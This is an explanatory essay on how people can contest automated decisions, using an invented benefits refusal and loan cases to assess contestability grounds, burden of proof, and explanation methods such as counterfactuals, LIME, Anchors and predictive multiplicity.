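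The argument from rarity is partly right. In the invented audit of Ana's office, one decision in 200 was wrong, and ordinary testing could have caught the mistake without any explanation to applicants. But if a clerk mistypes a single income, an auditor has no pattern to find, and the applicant may be the only person who would notice. The office can't know in advance which refusals contain such a mistake, so it can't explain only those. Rarity is therefore a poor reason not to add a few lines to every refusal letter, though it is a better reason not to do an expensive study of a neural network for every applicant.

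### Could ordinary people use the reasons?

Huang and Grote also report Grote and Paulo's argument that interpreting explanations of algorithms correctly takes knowledge of both statistics and the subject, which laypeople can't be expected to have. Grote and Paulo compare this to public trust in science, where experts check results and everyone else relies on institutions to make sure the experts are competent.

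Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, holds that a useful explanation should identify factors that made a difference to the decision and should suit the person asking. If someone steals a car, an engineer might want to know how the glass broke, while a friend of the thief would want to know the motive. Taylor argues that the explanations people have moral grounds for wanting, including those that give reasons, are difficult or impossible to extract from many automated systems, and that it would be better to judge the systems by their outcomes.

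Both arguments are strong against a list of a neural network's weights, but much weaker against reasons that a caseworker could give over the phone. Vredenburgh cites Indiana, where the state tried to automate welfare decisions. People received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to call. Previously, a caseworker would have told them which document or signature was missing, and they could have understood that answer without knowing any statistics.

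Checking outcomes works only if someone knows what the right outcome would have been. An auditor can work out the right decision about Ana's benefit from the law, but a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can compare refusal rates across groups, which might reveal discrimination, but it can't confirm that any particular refusal was right.

### Does the algorithm need explaining, or the decision?

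Robbins objects to the popular principle that AI should be explainable. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He asks his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but "I don't know" is a good enough answer when she suddenly starts dancing.

One of Robbins's examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins thinks people should judge it by its accuracy alone, since the operator might also have missed any case it misses. This assumes that operators don't become less alert when the program stays silent, but the general point is sound. It also helps Ana, because refusing someone a benefit is plainly a decision that needs reasons, even if a program makes it.

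Robbins's choice of audience helps Ana less. He wants explanations mainly to let people keep control of algorithms, so he addresses them to the person using the algorithm. He says an applicant who learned that her debts were too high for her income wouldn't know whether they were high enough to justify a refusal. But Ana has a reason to check the total, while the official who handles her file has many others to deal with and no particular reason to doubt it.

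Robbins adds that explainable machine learning is self-defeating, because an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable, and anyone who knows that could write them into an ordinary rule program. Buijsman replies that people can often judge a decision without being able to write down rules for making it. They can recognise a good driver, or tell whether someone has identified a cat for the right reasons, without being able to define either exactly. Lending seems similar. A loan officer may know that missed payments are an acceptable consideration and skin colour is not, and still need data to find out how much a missed payment should count.

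Robbins is right about Ana's benefit, though. The law lists every consideration and sets exactly how much each one counts, so a learned model could only add mistakes.

### Credit scores and "regulatory fiction"

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that lenders can comply with a duty to explain and still tell borrowers nothing useful. A lender might tell a man that his age of 55 contributed 40% towards his rejection. Or it might tell him that income generally makes up half of the score, when his credit history decided his own case. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction" because it formally satisfies the rules but doesn't help the borrower act.

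Some of the evidence comes from studies in which lawyers saw passages of text with highlights on the fragments that had most influenced an AI's classification. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the highlights, since they were used to working with facts and arguments. That is a good reason not to send such output to borrowers, but it doesn't show how borrowers would cope with a plain list of the factors that counted against them.

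Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they support it. Judges aren't expected to describe the brain activity that led to a ruling, but they are expected to justify it. A Polish court that consults an expert can't do this merely by saying that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have to meet the same standard. The bank owes the borrower the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them.

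With invented figures, such a justification might read:

> Your income is €1,800 a month. Repayments on your current debts and the new loan would come to €750. We do not lend if repayments would exceed a third of income, which for you is €600, because borrowers above that level often fall behind.

The borrower can check each figure and question whether a third is a sensible limit. But the lender can write this letter only if it has such a rule. Suppose its justification is instead that it refuses everyone whose risk of default is above 20%, and that a neural network puts this borrower's risk at 27%. No law or contract can show that the 27% is correct, so someone still has to examine the model. The legal justification adds something that the technical account lacks, but can't replace that account.

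### Reasons written after the decision

Górski suggests that language models could write these justifications, using the facts of the case and the output of technical explanation tools. Because the models sometimes invent facts, he would add a layer of logical rules written by experts. Even if every fact is true, the stated reasons may not be the ones that led to the decision.

Suppose a lender's neural network relies heavily on postcodes. A hundred applicants have new jobs and otherwise similar records, and 50 live in each of two districts. The lender accepts 45 from one district and 5 from the other. A language model then writes to tell everyone the lender refused that they haven't been in their job long enough. This is true and sounds like a respectable reason, but it is just as true of the 50 people the lender accepted. Someone who read only one letter couldn't discover this.

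Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" for lawmakers who want transparency. Like Rudin, they prefer models that people can interpret directly, even though this may sometimes reduce accuracy. An applicant can then compare the letter with the rule itself. If the model is opaque, the lender can at least test the letter by changing the fact it cites and running the program again. If the program would still have refused an applicant after five years in her job, her new job alone can't account for the refusal.

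The real cause of a decision matters more when the decision-maker had more choice. The law in Ana's case allows only one right answer for each household. If her income had been over the limit, the refusal would have been correct even if the program had reached it through a faulty sum, and a justification written later could have proved it. But a lender has discretion, and it may refuse an applicant because she has too much debt but not because of her race. If she has a lot of debt, the refusal could be acceptable or unacceptable depending on what caused it, and a justification written without looking at the cause can't show which.

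### What public authorities owe citizens

Unlike a private lender, which can pursue its own profit, a benefits office exercises power on behalf of the public. Reuben Binns, quoted by Huang and Grote, applies the idea of public reason to such cases: "rules, institutions and decisions need to be justifiable by common principles", not by controversial claims that citizens might reasonably reject.

Suppose the office used a learned model to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud. It could defend investigating people whose declared income didn't match their tax records, because everyone has an interest in the money going to those who qualify. It would be much harder to defend investigating people because they wore green socks. Even if wearing green socks did correlate with fraud, claimants could reasonably object if nobody could give them a better reason for the investigation. Binns's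 test will not settle every case, since people disagree about which objections are reasonable. Vredenburgh asks for less. Institutions must state the rule and the main reasons for it, whether or not every reasonable citizen would accept them.

Seth Lazar is more concerned with who can check that officials are using their power properly. In Taylor's summary of his view, the people who authorise a power must be able to determine that it is being used legitimately and with proper authority, which requires explainable systems. In a democracy, those people are the citizens as a whole. This partly answers the objection that laypeople can't understand explanations, because journalists, courts and members of parliament can examine a program on everyone's behalf. It also means the office would owe the public an explanation even if no applicant asked for one.

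In the case of Ana's benefit, the legislature has already supplied most of the justification. It debated whether a child's wages should count, decided that they should not, and published the result as Article 2. The office doesn't have to defend that choice in every case. But it can rely on the legislature's authority only if its program applies the law as passed, which version 4.2 did not do.

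## On what grounds can a person contest a program's decision?

Ana has until 30 June to object. Her objection needs a ground, which is a reason that, if true, entitles her to a review or a reversal. She could object that a child's wages were counted, because Article 2 excludes them. "We can't manage without the money" isn't a ground, even if it's true, because only income matters under the law.

### Changing a past decision

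Contesting a decision means demanding that somebody review or reverse it because it was wrong or improper. Recourse means changing one's own situation so that a future decision comes out differently. If Ana's son cut his hours to get the family under the faulty program's limit, that would be recourse, but it wouldn't correct the program's mistake.

Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". They deliberately say "information" rather than "explanation". If a lender's model made a very uncertain prediction about an applicant, the uncertainty wouldn't explain why she was refused, but she could cite it when asking for a review. "Revoked" also covers milder remedies, such as correcting a record or running the program again.

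They distinguish two standards for this information. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that a review should begin, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Their definition requires only the triggering standard, which Ana can meet with her own sum. Before reversing the refusal, a reviewer would also want to confirm that her son counts as a child under the law and that she has no other income.

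The definition is deliberately limited to one person and one past decision, and for simplicity it assumes that no human had the final say. Huang and Grote contrast it with the wider view of Kars Alfrink and colleagues, who see contestability as part of "a procedural relationship between decision-subjects and human controllers". According to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), Alfrink and colleagues' framework sets requirements for every stage of a system's life, from the business case and the training data to monitoring after launch. On this view, even before the program refused anyone, people could have contested the office's plan to test version 4.2 on only 40 made-up households. Huang and Grote would treat that plan as a matter of justifying the program as a whole. Their narrow definition is more useful for deciding what to put in a refusal letter, but it applies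 only after someone has been refused.

People ask for something closer to the wide view. In 2019 the Australian government proposed a principle that people should be able to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 responses from companies, universities, community groups and others. Many wanted the principle to also cover a system's design, including its training data and decision rules, how an organisation uses it, and how it affects whole groups. One public body suggested that people who might be affected by an algorithm in future should also be able to contest it. Several respondents conceded that individuals would find it hard to challenge a system's design, and some wanted class actions and independent oversight as well. Academics and businesses wrote most of the responses, and the researchers warn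 that the vulnerable communities most exposed to such decisions are largely missing.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 real disputes. People often began by contesting one harmful decision, then went on to challenge the system's design and the institution's practices.

### Seven grounds

A person who wants a particular decision reversed has to be more specific. The seven grounds described here aren't a complete list, and a case may involve several.

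Wrong input data and faulty code can look the same to the person contesting a decision. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whom a bank refuses a mortgage because her debts are supposedly too high for her income. Suppose the bank allows repayments of up to 35% of income, and she earns 3,000 euros a month and repays 900, which is 30%. If the bank's file says she repays 1,200 euros, perhaps because it still lists a loan she has paid off, the data are wrong. If the file correctly says 900 but the program calculated 40%, the code doesn't follow the bank's own rule. To tell which error occurred, Aisha needs to see the figures the bank used as well as the result.

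A person who names the wrong ground can lose the case. If Ana wrote "you have our income wrong", a clerk might compare the recorded 1,700 and 150 euros with the family's payslips, find that they matched, and reject her objection. She has to say that the figures are right and that the program shouldn't have added them together.

Sometimes the code follows the rule correctly, but the rule is unlawful. Pi and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits algorithm, which treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors. Comparing such a program with its instructions would reveal no mistake. To contest the decision, a family would need the list of factors and the law that forbids one of them. A rule is harder to contest if the only objection is that it is unfair. An applicant who thinks 300 euros per child is too little can take her complaint to parliament, but she has no ground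 at the benefits office unless a higher law lets a reviewer set the rule aside.

A program may also have no way to take in a fact that matters. If Ana's law let the office waive the income limit for hardship, but the program had no field for hardship, it would refuse a family over the limit whose flat had burned down, even though every entry in their file was correct. The family would need proof of the fire, the clause that makes it relevant, and a list of the facts the program considered.

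Race or age may have made the difference in a learned model's decision even if nobody wrote a rule that mentions it. Huang and Grote describe Kenji, a rejected job applicant who would have been hired if he had had one more year of experience, or if he were white. They argue that he should be able to contest the decision on the ground that his race made the difference, even if the employer prefers to talk about experience. Proof may also come from other people's results. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, recounts how a US regulator obtained a $365,000 settlement from the tutoring company iTutorGroup after the pattern of its rejections showed that its hiring software was filtering out older applicants.

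A decision's link to a protected characteristic is often indirect. Kyle Behm, the applicant with bipolar disorder who scored "red" on a personality test, would have had to show that the score cost him the jobs, that his illness caused the score, and that the illness didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point, but another applicant with the same illness and score might not.

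A model can be generally accurate and use no forbidden inputs, but still make a wrong prediction about one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply to him. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has to give a reason to think he is in the other 5%. To do that, he needs to know that his diet led to the prediction and have enough medical knowledge to see why that matters.

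Finally, a person can contest a decision on the ground that the authority had no power to make it or skipped a step the law requires. They can do this without understanding the program. *contestability and law* cites *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court sided with John Kelly and others after New York City stopped his welfare payments without a full hearing. When Idaho called the formula behind its Medicaid care budgets a trade secret, people whose budgets had shrunk argued that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a court order for a new system, but Pi and colleagues report that the state has not yet fully put it into effect.

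Even procedural grounds depend on records. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a visa applicant's lawyer asked whether officers were deciding for themselves when their software reduced each application to a single truncated spreadsheet row. The court held that the officer had reasoned freely. But *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) points out that the spreadsheets had been deleted daily, so the applicant couldn't examine what the officer had seen.

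The evidence needed for each ground, and its use to Ana, would be roughly as follows:

| Ground | Enough to trigger a review | Enough to overturn | Could Ana raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | A document that contradicts the file | The figure used, its source, and a new result with the right figure | No, the incomes on file are correct |
| Code departs from the rule | A result that doesn't fit the rule | The rule, the figures used and a correct calculation | Yes |
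| Unlawful or unfair rule | The rule as applied, and a law it seems to break | A finding that the law forbids the rule | Only if the office's written instructions left out Article 2 |
| Fact the program can't take in | Proof of the fact, and the clause that makes it relevant | Also a record showing that nobody considered it | No, the file lists her son as a child and gives his wages |
| Forbidden characteristic | A similar person who got a better result | The program's answer when only that characteristic changes, or a pattern across many people | Nothing suggests it |
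| Wrong prediction | A reason why the usual pattern doesn't fit this person | The factors behind the prediction, and better evidence about the person | No, the program predicts nothing |
| No authority or improper procedure | A missing notice, hearing or approval | The legal requirement, and a log of who did what and when | Only if the office skipped a required step |

To argue her strongest ground, Ana needs only each person's income as the office counted it, her limit, and the full text of the rules on income. The letter with the calculation and the articles on the back gives her all of this.

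### Who has to prove it?

An applicant who wants recourse can cooperate with the lender because both assume the refusal was correct. Huang and Grote call contesting adversarial because the applicant believes something went wrong, and the institution may lose money or trust if she proves it. Ana's office could afford to pay one more household, but if it admitted that the code was faulty, it would have to deal with 119 others.

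The disputes that Pi and colleagues studied show how institutions defend themselves. Air Canada said that its chatbot, which had misled a customer, was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". The software company Workday argued that it only supplied a tool for screening job applicants and that employers made the decisions, but the court rejected this argument. In Arkansas, officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting changes to the algorithm that had cut people's home care. These disputes all reached the news or the courts, so they leave out institutions that quietly corrected a mistake. Institutions can also benefit from objections because, as Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) note, a challenge can uncover errors that affect many people.

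Huang and Grote assume that the person contesting a decision has to find the error, while developers and authorities have to show that the model is reliable in general. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator should instead have to demonstrate that the contested decision was fair and followed the rules. The burden of proof mattered in Australia's scheme for automatically raising welfare debts. By law, the government had to prove that a person owed money, but in its letters it pressed people to prove that they didn't. Many people never contested their letters. Lyons and colleagues recount that a tribunal overturned some of the debts, but the scheme continued until a class action forced the government to concede that it was unlawful.

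Putting the whole burden on the affected person can also trap them. Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in lawsuits about AI, in which claimants can't justify a request for evidence without information that only the other side has, and the other side doesn't have to share that information until the claimants justify the request.

In a survey of 168 legal cases, Stewart found that people who had obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those without any succeeded in one of 11. Stewart warns that this doesn't show that access causes success, since stronger cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. The sorting of borderline cases also inflates the gap, because Stewart counted them as having partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Claimants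 with evidence still needed a legal ground. All six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, because a US law shields platforms from liability.

Huang and Grote's two standards suggest a reasonable way to divide the burden of proof. Ana would have to show a serious possibility of error, and the office, which holds the program and the files, would then have to show that its refusal was right. The office could do this without publishing the code. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so logs, internal documents or supervised tests may be enough. For example, the office could rerun version 4.2 with her son's wages set to zero. The program would then grant the benefit, showing everyone that his 150 euros had caused the refusal.

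### How much should the procedure spell out?

The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in the United States, alongside regulation of the systems themselves. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, sort procedures for contesting along two axes. A contestation rule fixes the details in advance, such as deadlines and what a complaint must contain, while a contestation standard only grants the right and leaves the details to whoever applies it later. A procedural right covers only the process, and a substantive one also says which grounds count. Ana's law could therefore take four forms:

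| | Process only | Process and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | Applicants may object within 30 days, and the office must reply within 30 days. | The same deadlines apply, and the office must reverse any refusal that counted a child's wages. |
| **Standard** | Applicants may contest a refusal. | Applicants may contest a refusal that treats them unfairly. |

A rule that names the grounds would suit Ana best, because she could point to hers. A standard would be more help to someone with a problem the legislators hadn't foreseen, such as the family whose flat burned down. A law can combine a rule and a standard by fixing the deadlines, listing the common grounds and adding a general one.

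Leaving the process vague also causes problems. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) cites Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users. Among the 230 who had appealed against a platform's decision, some had received no instructions on how to appeal, and others never got a reply. Some of those who hadn't appealed said they didn't know how, or didn't expect an answer.

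The outcome of a challenge also depends on the reviewer's powers. Lyons and colleagues describe two kinds of review in Australian administrative law. In a merits review, the reviewer considers the facts, the law and government policy, and can replace the original decision. In a judicial review, the court considers only whether the decision was made lawfully, and if it wasn't, can order the original decision-maker to decide again. Under a system like this, a merits reviewer could grant Ana the benefit, but a court could only send her case back. If the office then ran version 4.2 on the same file, she would get the same refusal.

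### Disputes as formal arguments

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating part of the review by treating it as a formal exchange in which the institution and the affected person take turns making arguments. Each argument consists of a premise and a conclusion in a language that both sides have agreed on. A bare assertion is the weakest kind of argument, and one based on recorded facts is generally the strongest. The appeal succeeds if the institution can't answer the person's last argument, and fails if the person runs out of strong arguments.

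Ana's dispute would begin with the office asserting, without giving reasons, that the refusal is correct. She denies it, which amounts to asking why. The office replies that her household's income is 1,850 euros and her limit is 1,800. She disputes the 1,850, and the office points to the recorded incomes of 1,700 and 150 euros. She then cites Article 2 and the record that her son is a child. An explicit exception takes priority over a general rule, so her argument is stronger than the office's, and she wins because the office has no counterargument.

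Dignum and colleagues list seven kinds of argument that such a system might allow. A person could argue, for example, that the institution has its facts wrong, that it turned a norm into code incorrectly, or that it gave a different answer to someone in the same position. Ana is making the second of these arguments. Nobody has to open the program, because the exchange needs only the inputs, the output and the norms. The researchers mention a prototype of an automatic arbitrator, but say that the approach still needs testing in practice.

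The main objection is that someone must first write down the norms completely. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, shows how much this involves. It proposes that every automated system come with a "compliance contract", a formal specification of the legal and other requirements the system has to meet. When someone contests a decision, a monitor checks whether the system kept to the contract in that case. The check requires a record of the inputs, the relevant circumstances at the time, and the version of the program.

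Aler Tubella and colleagues use the example of Lufthansa, whose fares rose by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The airline had to show the German competition authority, among other things, that its prices were comparable to those of earlier years, and the authority cleared it. To make "comparable" something a computer can check, they suggest that a fare category's price range should be within 30% of its average for the same route and day over the previous five years. This rule is precise, but somebody had to choose the 30%. A passenger who thought a 29% increase was abusive would automatically lose, even though the disagreement is about where the limit should be.

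Like a proof of correctness, the monitor is only as good as its specification. If the contract left out Article 2, the monitor would reject Ana's appeal. Aler Tubella and colleagues accept that norms are hard to capture accurately, and expect their method to work best where the regulations are clear and depend little on the outside world. They want lawyers, and if possible users and regulators, to check the contract beforehand, so that someone might notice the missing article. Dignum and colleagues say people should also be able to contest the list of permitted arguments.

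## Do the usual explanation methods show that a decision was wrong?

The benefits office could explain Ana's refusal by telling her, "With 51 euros less income, you would have qualified." This accurately describes the program, which counted 1,850 euros and would have accepted 1,799. But it doesn't show Ana the mistake, and she would probably conclude that her family earns slightly too much.

"If your son had earned nothing, you would have qualified" is equally true. Anyone who knew Article 2 would find it suspicious, because his wages shouldn't matter. Both sentences are counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Whether Ana notices the error may depend on which one the office sends.

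### Counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors

The best-known explanation methods were developed for learned models, which have no written rule to quote. In an invented example, Lena earns 2,400 euros a month and owes 9,000. A lender's model puts her chance of repaying a loan at 64%, but the lender requires at least 70%.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people like Lena about the smallest change that would have got them the loan. A computer searches for changed data x′ that minimise

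λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is Lena's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed data x′, and y′ is the output she needs, 70%. The first term penalises missing that target, and the computer raises the weight λ until the output is close enough. The second term, d, measures how far the changed data are from the real data. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much people typically differ on that input (the median absolute deviation), then adding up the results.

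Suppose the typical difference is 500 euros for income and 3,000 euros for debts. Lena would reach 70% with 300 euros more income, a distance of 300/500 = 0.6, or with 2,400 euros less debt, a distance of 2,400/3,000 = 0.8. The distance for income is smaller, so the lender would tell her, "If you had earned 2,700 euros, you would have got the loan."

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) gives the influence of each input instead. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how it makes many altered copies of a person's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula g to the results. For a table of facts like Lena's, it chooses the g that minimises

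Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, π(z) is larger the more the copy resembles Lena, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas. The result might be that each extra 100 euros of income adds 2 percentage points to her chance of repaying, and each extra 1,000 euros of debt takes away 2.5. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model behaves irregularly even close to the person, there may be no simple formula that fits.

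The same researchers later proposed a method that produces rules. According to Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, an anchor is a rule A that is true of the person and almost settles the decision, whatever the rest of the data:

P(z gets the same decision as x | z satisfies A) ≥ 0.95

The paper's examples use 95%, but anyone using the method can choose another level. If several rules pass, the method selects the one that covers the most cases. Lena's anchor might be that applicants with income below 2,500 euros and debts above 8,000 euros are refused. For a model trained on real loans, one anchor was a FICO score (an American credit rating) of 649 or less.

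These explanations can be unstable. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated methods on whether they give similar explanations in similar cases. LIME, Anchors and DiCE, a popular counterfactual method, got the lowest score, 1 out of 5. The scores are the researchers' judgements from the literature, not measurements.

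### An error somewhere nearby

Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions as well as understand them. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) worked out mathematically how much such explanations can help.

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the lender's own aims. A decision is normatively correct if it matches whether the applicant would in fact repay, and epistemically correct if it matches what the applicant's data warrant. Suppose 100 applicants have identical data and 60 of them would repay. If the lender requires a 70% chance of repayment, refusing all 100 is epistemically correct, but 60 of the refusals are normatively wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out moral objections, such as that the threshold is too strict or the data reflect discrimination.

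They then distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest case for reversing a decision to the weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Facts the model didn't consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The refusal isn't what the applicant's true data warrant | Wrong inputs, or equally good models that disagree |
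| Somewhere contestability | A decision about the applicant or someone with similar data is wrong | A counterfactual or anchor that clashes with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | An estimated probability is wrong for the applicant or someone similar, perhaps without affecting any decision | A LIME result that clashes with a sound intuition |

Selbst and Barocas proposed that people can find errors by combining explanations with their intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three such intuitions and generously assume that each is correct where someone applies it.

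One intuition is that very similar people should get the same decision. If a counterfactual shows that the model would accept an almost identical applicant, one of the two decisions must be wrong (Theorem 1), but it may be the acceptance rather than the refusal.

For example, suppose every applicant has a score x between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and the lender should accept anyone above 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the chance as 2x for scores below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for the rest. An applicant with a score of 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. The counterfactual is an applicant with a score of 0.26, who gets an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. The two are similar and should get the same decision, so one of the decisions must be wrong. But their true chances of repaying are 20% and 26%, so the lender should refuse both, and the wrong decision is the loan to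 the counterfactual applicant.

Another intuition is that a better record should never lower someone's chances. In the same example, LIME would show the model's estimate falling as the score rises around 0.6, although the true chance rises. The model's estimates must therefore be wrong somewhere nearby (Theorem 2), and at 0.55 the model estimates 90% instead of 55%. Yet it correctly accepts everyone with a score between 0.5 and 0.7. The theorem also requires the average squared error of LIME's formula to be smaller than the variance of the term that points the wrong way, since otherwise the wrong direction could come from a bad fit.

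The third intuition is that certain facts are reason enough for a decision. Suppose large savings are always sufficient reason to lend, but the anchor "loans of more than three years are refused" has 95% precision. The model then accepts only 5% of the altered copies with loans that long. If more than 5% of all the copies combine such a loan with large savings, the model must be wrongly refusing some of those (Theorem 3). In the counterexample to this theorem, the sufficient reason isn't true of the person who received the explanation. If it were, it would prove the refusal wrong without the anchor.

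Anchors for different inputs to the same model can also conflict. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) found such conflicts in every dataset it examined.

Freiesleben and colleagues call a nearby error "a very weak signal", because most models make errors somewhere. The signal is certainly weak when the error is a clash with the first intuition, because any threshold separates people who are almost identical, as Ana's law does with households on 1,799 and 1,800 euros. A lender can always reply that the line had to be drawn somewhere.

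Some clashes are harder to dismiss. In a model that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on 1,000 German credit records, one refused applicant would have been accepted after raising the requested loan from 1,344 to 1,382. No sensible threshold makes a larger loan easier to get. The clash doesn't prove the refusal wrong, but it would be reasonable to review it. The example doesn't show how common such cases are, because the researchers picked the closest counterfactual among all the refused applicants, and their model was a decision tree that they let grow without limit. The model was right 68% of the time, while 70% of the applicants were good risks, so lending to everyone would have been right about as often.

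Ana is in a better position than a borrower like Lena. Under the law, her son's wages don't count, but her program gives different answers with and without them. One answer must therefore be wrong, and Ana can use the law to work out which. Lena can't use the law to work out whether she will repay.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what an explanation reveals about a model's other decisions. The paper calls an explanation informative if it lets the recipient rule out patterns of decisions that the decision alone left possible. It proves that common explanations, including counterfactuals and anchors, aren't informative when the model may be arbitrarily complex. These explanations become informative if the recipient also knows that the model is simple or stable, for example that it is a shallow decision tree or that its output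 never changes abruptly. A lender could therefore make its explanations more useful by guaranteeing, for example, that a 100-euro change in income never changes the estimate by more than 3 points.

### A hundred models and one applicant

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can be enough to overturn a decision when the usual explanations aren't. One is predictive multiplicity, which means that models with the same overall accuracy give different answers about the same person. Lena could get different answers because training a model involves many choices, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process.

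Let a be the share of these models that would accept her. Her data warrant either acceptance or refusal, even if nobody knows which. If acceptance is right, the models that refuse her are wrong, and their share is 1 − a. If refusal is right, the models that accept her are wrong, and their share is a. The chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her is therefore at least the smaller of the two (Theorem 4):

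P(wrong) ≥ min(a, 1 − a)

Suppose the lender trains 100 equally supported models, and 62 refuse Lena while 38 accept her. The estimated chance that the decision is wrong is at least 38%, whichever answer is right.

This figure applies to a model chosen at random, before anyone knows what it decided. It isn't the chance that Lena's refusal was wrong. If her data warrant a refusal, all 62 refusing models are right about her, including the lender's. To calculate the chance that her refusal was wrong, we would need to know how often applicants deserve the loan when the models split 62–38 on them.

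The bound can also never exceed 50%, so it can't show that a decision was more likely wrong than right. If 90 of the 100 models accepted Lena and the lender used one of the ten that didn't, the bound would be only 10%, yet she would have a much better argument than before, because her refusal would look like bad luck. That argument depends on most of the models being right, which the theorem doesn't assume. If all 100 refused her, the bound would be zero, even if they had all learned the same mistake from the same data.

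The theorem assumes that Lena's data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model. A lender might accept the first assumption, since it relies on those data itself, but it would probably dispute the second by saying it chose its model for good reasons, such as accuracy or fairness. Freiesleben and colleagues partly anticipate this by comparing only models from the same selection process that meet the same performance standard. If the lender's model differs from the others only in its random starting numbers, the lender has no reason to trust it more. But the lender describes the selection process, and could describe it so narrowly that hardly any models disagree. The researchers therefore want the models sampled at random and without regard to the applicant's data.

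The meaning of a split also depends on the models' estimates. If all 100 estimates for Lena fall between 68% and 72%, she is a borderline case, and the lender can say that it has to set a cutoff somewhere. If they range from 40% to 95%, the lender knows very little about her and has a much weaker excuse for treating one model's answer as final. A report to the applicant should include both the split and the range of estimates.

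### Wrong records and new facts

The case is simpler when an input is wrong. Suppose 3,000 euros of Lena's recorded debts belong to a loan she has already paid off. With her true debts of 6,000 euros, the same model estimates 71.5% and accepts her. If she can prove the true figure and the model is right, the refusal was epistemically wrong (Theorem 5). The lender can hardly dispute that the model is right, because it uses that model for everyone.

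To make this case, Lena has to be able to see her file and run the model with the corrected figure. The counterfactual she received wouldn't have helped, because it was about her income, and the mistake was in her debts. Huang and Grote make the same point about Aisha, whose bank had the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual that mentioned the ratio would have alerted her, but errors in records are more or less random, so nobody can ensure that the explanation mentions the incorrect figure. They recommend asking people to check their records directly.

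Wachter and colleagues, however, reasonably argue that when an organisation holds tens of thousands of entries about a person, a counterfactual can show the person where to start looking. But a lender whose model uses 20 facts can print them all, and one whose model uses thousands could print the full list with the most influential entries at the top, so people wouldn't have to rely on a single counterfactual.

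The remaining kind, overruling evidence, consists of relevant facts that the model never considered. If a program flags a student for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Yaojun's thalassemia is another example, because the hospital model that predicted fatigue from his vegan diet never considered it.

Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such evidence with a proof that considering more facts never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, provided the lender uses the best possible model both with and without those facts (Theorem 6). As stated, the theorem holds only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 200 applicants look identical, each with an 81% chance. The lender accepts them all, and 38 default. A new fact then divides them into 100 people with a 90% chance and 100 with a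 72% chance. The lender accepts the first group, of whom 10 default, and refuses the second, of whom 72 would have repaid. Wrong decisions rise from 38 to 82. The lender may still be better off, since a threshold of 80% makes sense if a default costs it four times as much as a missed customer. If a missed customer counts as 1 and a default as 4, its losses fall from 152 to 112. More evidence therefore helps the lender achieve its aims, but it can increase the number of people the lender wrongly refuses.

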